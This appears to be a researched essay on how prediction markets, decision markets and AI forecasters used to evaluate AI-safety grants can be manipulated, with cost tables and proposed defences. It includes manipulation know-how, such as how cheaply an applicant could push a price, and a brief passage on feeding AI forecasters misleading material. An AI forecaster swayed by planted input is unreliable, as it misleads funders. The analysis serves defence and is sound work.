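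Laboratory markets differ from real ones, however. The traders are typically undergraduates judging something abstract, such as the number of balls in an urn, and most experiments include only a handful of markets (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). The laboratory evidence is also mixed. The results in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) challenge the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

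Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, each with at least ten traders. About an eighth concerned AI. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In the first group they bought Yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in the second they bought No shares until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move that far.

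Other traders did not fully correct the bets. The 10-point gap between the first two groups was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.9 after 60 days in the markets that remained open. A push that cost at most $2 therefore kept more than half its effect for two months.

Within a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of traders, and 17% in the others. In markets whose question was also on Metaculus, they had undone 47%, compared with 23% in the rest, though chance could explain that difference. A forecast from another site may help because it gives traders a reason to think the price is wrong.

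Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 of those. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Traders again reversed only part of the change during the six days with complete data. A real manipulator could do better by betting repeatedly.

Large bets can move even very busy markets. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the example of a French trader whose $45 million bet temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds in the 2024 election. Trump won, so the trader may simply have been well informed. With any large bet, onlookers have trouble telling whether the buyer knows something or wants to mislead them, because the orders can be identical.

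### What a push would cost a grant applicant

Manipulation on larger exchanges costs more, but still little compared with a grant. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses 173.7 million trades to estimate how much money usually accompanies a 5-point move. The table compares these figures and Manifold's with the $450,000 grant that PauseAI US requested.

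| Market | Size of push | Money needed | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, play money | 5 points | At most $2 | Under 0.001% |
| Manifold, real money | 4 points | $15.72 on average | 0.003% |
| Polymarket, least prominent fifth | 5 points | $5,171 (median) | 1.1% |
| Polymarket, technology | 5 points | $8,144 (median) | 1.8% |
| Polymarket, most prominent fifth | 5 points | $56,927 (median) | 13% |

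The real cost is lower because the manipulator owns the contracts afterwards and can sell them or hold them until the ruling. Suppose a technology contract has a fair price of 30 cents, and an applicant spends $8,144 to push it to 35 cents, paying an average of 32.5 cents per contract. The applicant gets about 25,000 contracts, worth roughly $7,500 at the fair price, so the expected loss is only about $630. That would be worth paying for a one in 700 chance of winning the grant.

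Ibrahim and Zaki also found that journalists seldom quote the markets that are cheapest to move, which gives some protection against manipulation for publicity. In the least prominent fifth of markets, only 0.55% of large, one-sided price moves were followed within a week by a news article citing the market, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. But a funder who promises to consult an obscure market removes that protection, because a manipulator then needs to persuade only the funder.

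Decision markets offer a cheaper opportunity for manipulation. Suppose a funder compares the market price of an applicant's success with a grant to the price without one. The applicant can bet against success in the "no grant" market, which makes the grant look more effective. If the funder then makes the grant, that market refunds all bets and the applicant loses nothing. If the funder declines, the applicant holds a bet on its own failure and can help bring that failure about.

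AI forecasters such as FutureSearch's have no market price to manipulate, but applicants can influence what the forecasters read. Claude mistook one evaluation of ControlAI for independent work even though the evaluation included a disclaimer, and an applicant who wanted to deceive the forecaster would leave the disclaimer out.

### Insider trading at AI companies

By February 2026, OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). An analytics firm had found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts that bet on events at OpenAI. In one case, thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that insiders placed the bets. By comparison, ClearMarket put all trading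 on Kalshi's pause contract up to early June at about $5,000, and Kalshi's own count was $27,258.

In May, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using internal search data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*). Federal law prohibits profiting from confidential information in this way, although the rules are looser than those for shares (KIOS, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). Other traders had noticed the account's large bets and urged each other to copy them. A manipulator could exploit this by opening a new account and betting heavily, as if on inside information, so that followers move the price further.

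The law is unsettled. Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) describes the case of an American soldier accused of using military secrets to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. To prove commodities fraud, prosecutors must show that the contracts concerned an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In October a judge left that question for trial. A contract on an OpenAI pause would probably qualify, because a pause affects customers and investors. It is less clear whether a contract on a test call between two governments would.

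On 23 November, the CFTC published permanent reporting rules for some event contracts, with guidance on identifying traders, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*. Some requirements won't take effect before late July 2027. The data may help investigators trace a suspicious bet, but usually only after a funder has made its decision.

### Influencing the ruling

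A trader can also win by persuading the people who rule on the result. On Polymarket, anyone can challenge a proposed result, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote on it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) warns that a few large holders have enough votes to influence rulings. A holder who has also bet on the contract has a conflict of interest.

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those settled through UMA. The rate would probably be higher for AI safety milestones, because their wording leaves more room for argument than that of a question about an election result or a football score. In almost all the disputed markets, traders kept betting during the day after the challenge, when they were betting partly on how the voters would rule.

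Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* describes a 2026 dispute over a contract on whether Strategy, a software company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. The rules referred to the date of the sale, but the first proposed result was No, and the voters upheld it after a challenge. A second challenge sent the contract to a final review. Polymarket had meanwhile added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count.

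Nothing suggests that Strategy chose its disclosure date to affect the bet. But under Polymarket's interpretation, a company that pauses training in December can make a market on the pause resolve No by waiting until January to announce it. Polymarket also clarified the rule only after people had bet on the original wording.

Another contract was a bet on whether Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. Its rules relied on a savings tracker, which showed more than $3 billion because it used the department's false figures. The judges had to choose between following the rules and giving the true answer. A contract that relied on an AI company's own safety dashboard would have the same weakness, so its rules should specify what happens if an independent audit contradicts the dashboard.

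On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually rules on it too. Some traders in the market on the extinction statement feared that its creator would buy Yes shares and then rule Yes regardless of what happened. Manifold promised to correct any false ruling. A grantee who writes and judges its own milestones has the same conflict of interest, and often nobody has promised to check its judgments.

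### Changing the event itself

Traders can sometimes change the event they are betting on. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. A trader who holds enough of these contracts can profit by buying bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting price, even if they lose a little on the bitcoin.

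Dai and colleagues found strong signs of this. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Prices then partly reversed, which they wouldn't have done if the traders had been reacting to real news. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the end lost 1% of the time in normal periods, but 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of trading went against it. They attribute the bursts to 821 accounts, which made $8.2 million in two months, mostly from small traders. They identified the accounts by their profits, so they may have included some that were just lucky.

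An AI milestone measured on a single day is open to similar tricks. A company could transfer engineers into its safety team the week before a staff count and move them back afterwards. Bets on incidents are more worrying, because a contract on whether an AI agent will break into a government computer gives someone a reason to arrange a break-in. A market with $4 of trading a day is too small to motivate this, but one with millions might be large enough. Deeper markets make the price harder to push but increase the reward for tampering with the event or the ruling.

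### Meeting the target on paper

Goodhart's law is a particular danger for milestones that companies can meet on paper. Such a milestone may track real preparedness until someone rewards companies for meeting it and their behavior changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI companies could stop a dangerous training run within 30 minutes. Before plans are rewarded, 80% of these companies have a written emergency plan, as do 20% of the others, so a company with a plan has an 80% chance of being able to stop a run. After funders and regulators start rewarding plans, every capable company has one, and so do 90% of the others. The chance that a company with a plan can stop a run falls to about 53%. The share of companies with plans has risen from 50% to 95%, but no company is better prepared.

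Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which researchers at West Virginia University exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI company that expected a drill could similarly put its best staff on the night shift. On the four-step scale for readiness, "drilled" is harder to fake than "announced" or "installed", but only if the drill is a surprise.

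Signature counts are easy to inflate too. FutureSearch's forecasts for ControlAI and PauseAI US depended on 250 and ten signatures from lawmakers, respectively. A campaign could reach such a number by weakening its text, though there is no sign that either group has done so. For example, a statement demanding binding limits on AI might attract 180 lawmakers, while one welcoming "international cooperation" might attract 260. The weaker statement would pass a threshold of 250 without committing its signatories to anything. A funder could set the wording in advance and later check how many signatories voted for a relevant bill.

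Targets for incidents create an incentive not to record them. In 2014, the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them. Heavy workloads and poor supervision were partly to blame, but some officers also described pressure to meet performance targets. An AI company with an incident target would find it even easier to hide cases, since there is often no outside victim to complain. It could also monitor its models less.

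### Choosing questions that are easy to win

Applicants usually know their own plans better than a funder does, so they can propose milestones they were about to reach anyway. Suppose one group promises ten things that each have a 90% chance of happening without the grant, such as publishing a report that is nearly finished. It will probably achieve nine. Another group attempts ten things that each have a 30% chance without the grant, and achieves five. The first group has the better success rate, but it does no better than expected, while the second achieves two more.

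A forecast of what would happen without the grant reveals this trick only if the forecaster knows what the applicant knows. A campaign could already have 240 signed letters and, without disclosing them, ask for money to reach 250. FutureSearch's cut-off date for the work that counts gives only partial protection, because it excludes finished work but not work that was almost finished.

Forecasters can improve their own records in the same way. A perfectly calibrated forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.02 on events with a 2% chance, so someone who answers only questions about the 2% events will look far more skilful. Funders should therefore compare forecasters only on questions that all of them answered.

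### Which defences are worth paying for

A funder could pay to make the market deeper, so that moving the price costs more. Under Manifold's usual pricing formula, an automatic trader holds a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares, sets the price at n/(n + y), and keeps the product of y and n constant when somebody trades. If the pool starts with L shares of each kind, the price is 50%. Moving it to 55% means raising the ratio of No to Yes shares to 55/45, so the number of No shares must grow from L to L × √(55/45), or about 1.106L. Each dollar spent on Yes shares adds one No share to the pool, so the move costs about 0.106L dollars. To make it cost $1,000, the funder must put in about $9,500.

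Two such markets for each of FutureSearch's 18 proposals, one with the grant and one without, would tie up about $340,000. Some of that money would come back, and much of the rest would go to accurate traders. But $1,000 still wouldn't deter someone who wanted a $450,000 grant. It makes more sense to buy several independent AI forecasts at about $1 each and investigate when a market price differs sharply from them.

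Averaging helps when the manipulation is brief. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle its five-minute bitcoin contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging window to the last 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million from apparent manipulation in the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, the same accounts made $8,000. A funder could similarly average counts of a company's safety staff taken on several random days. Averaging would help much less in a thin market like those on Manifold, where most of the change was still there a month after someone pushed the price.

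Having outsiders write the questions can stop applicants from setting their own tests, but the outsiders may not know which milestones matter. A reasonable compromise is to have the applicant propose a dozen milestones. An outsider then discards those likely to be reached without the grant and picks three of the rest at random, so the applicant can't prepare for just the easiest ones.

Random audits deter faking if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the saving. If a company could save $200,000 by faking its drills and would lose a $1 million grant if caught, auditors must catch it more than 20% of the time. If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting the fraud, they must audit more than 40% of cases. Large companies are harder to deter because losing a grant barely affects them, so audits of their claims need legal penalties or the threat of publicity.

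Several indicators are harder to game than one if different people control them. England and Wales also survey the public about crimes they have experienced, and police officers can't improve the survey's results by failing to record a report. For AI incidents, a funder could compare a company's reports with outside researchers' findings and the results of unannounced drills. Three numbers from the same company would add little protection, because one dishonest manager could change them all.

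Fixing the criteria in advance prevents late clarifications like Polymarket's, but it also gives people a precise target to game. To make gaming harder, a funder can publish what counts as success but keep the dates and details of the tests secret. It could leave a sealed copy of the test plan with a third party, so that applicants can check afterwards that nobody changed it. That check is useful even when nobody cheats, because it reduces the kind of distrust that Choo and colleagues observed.
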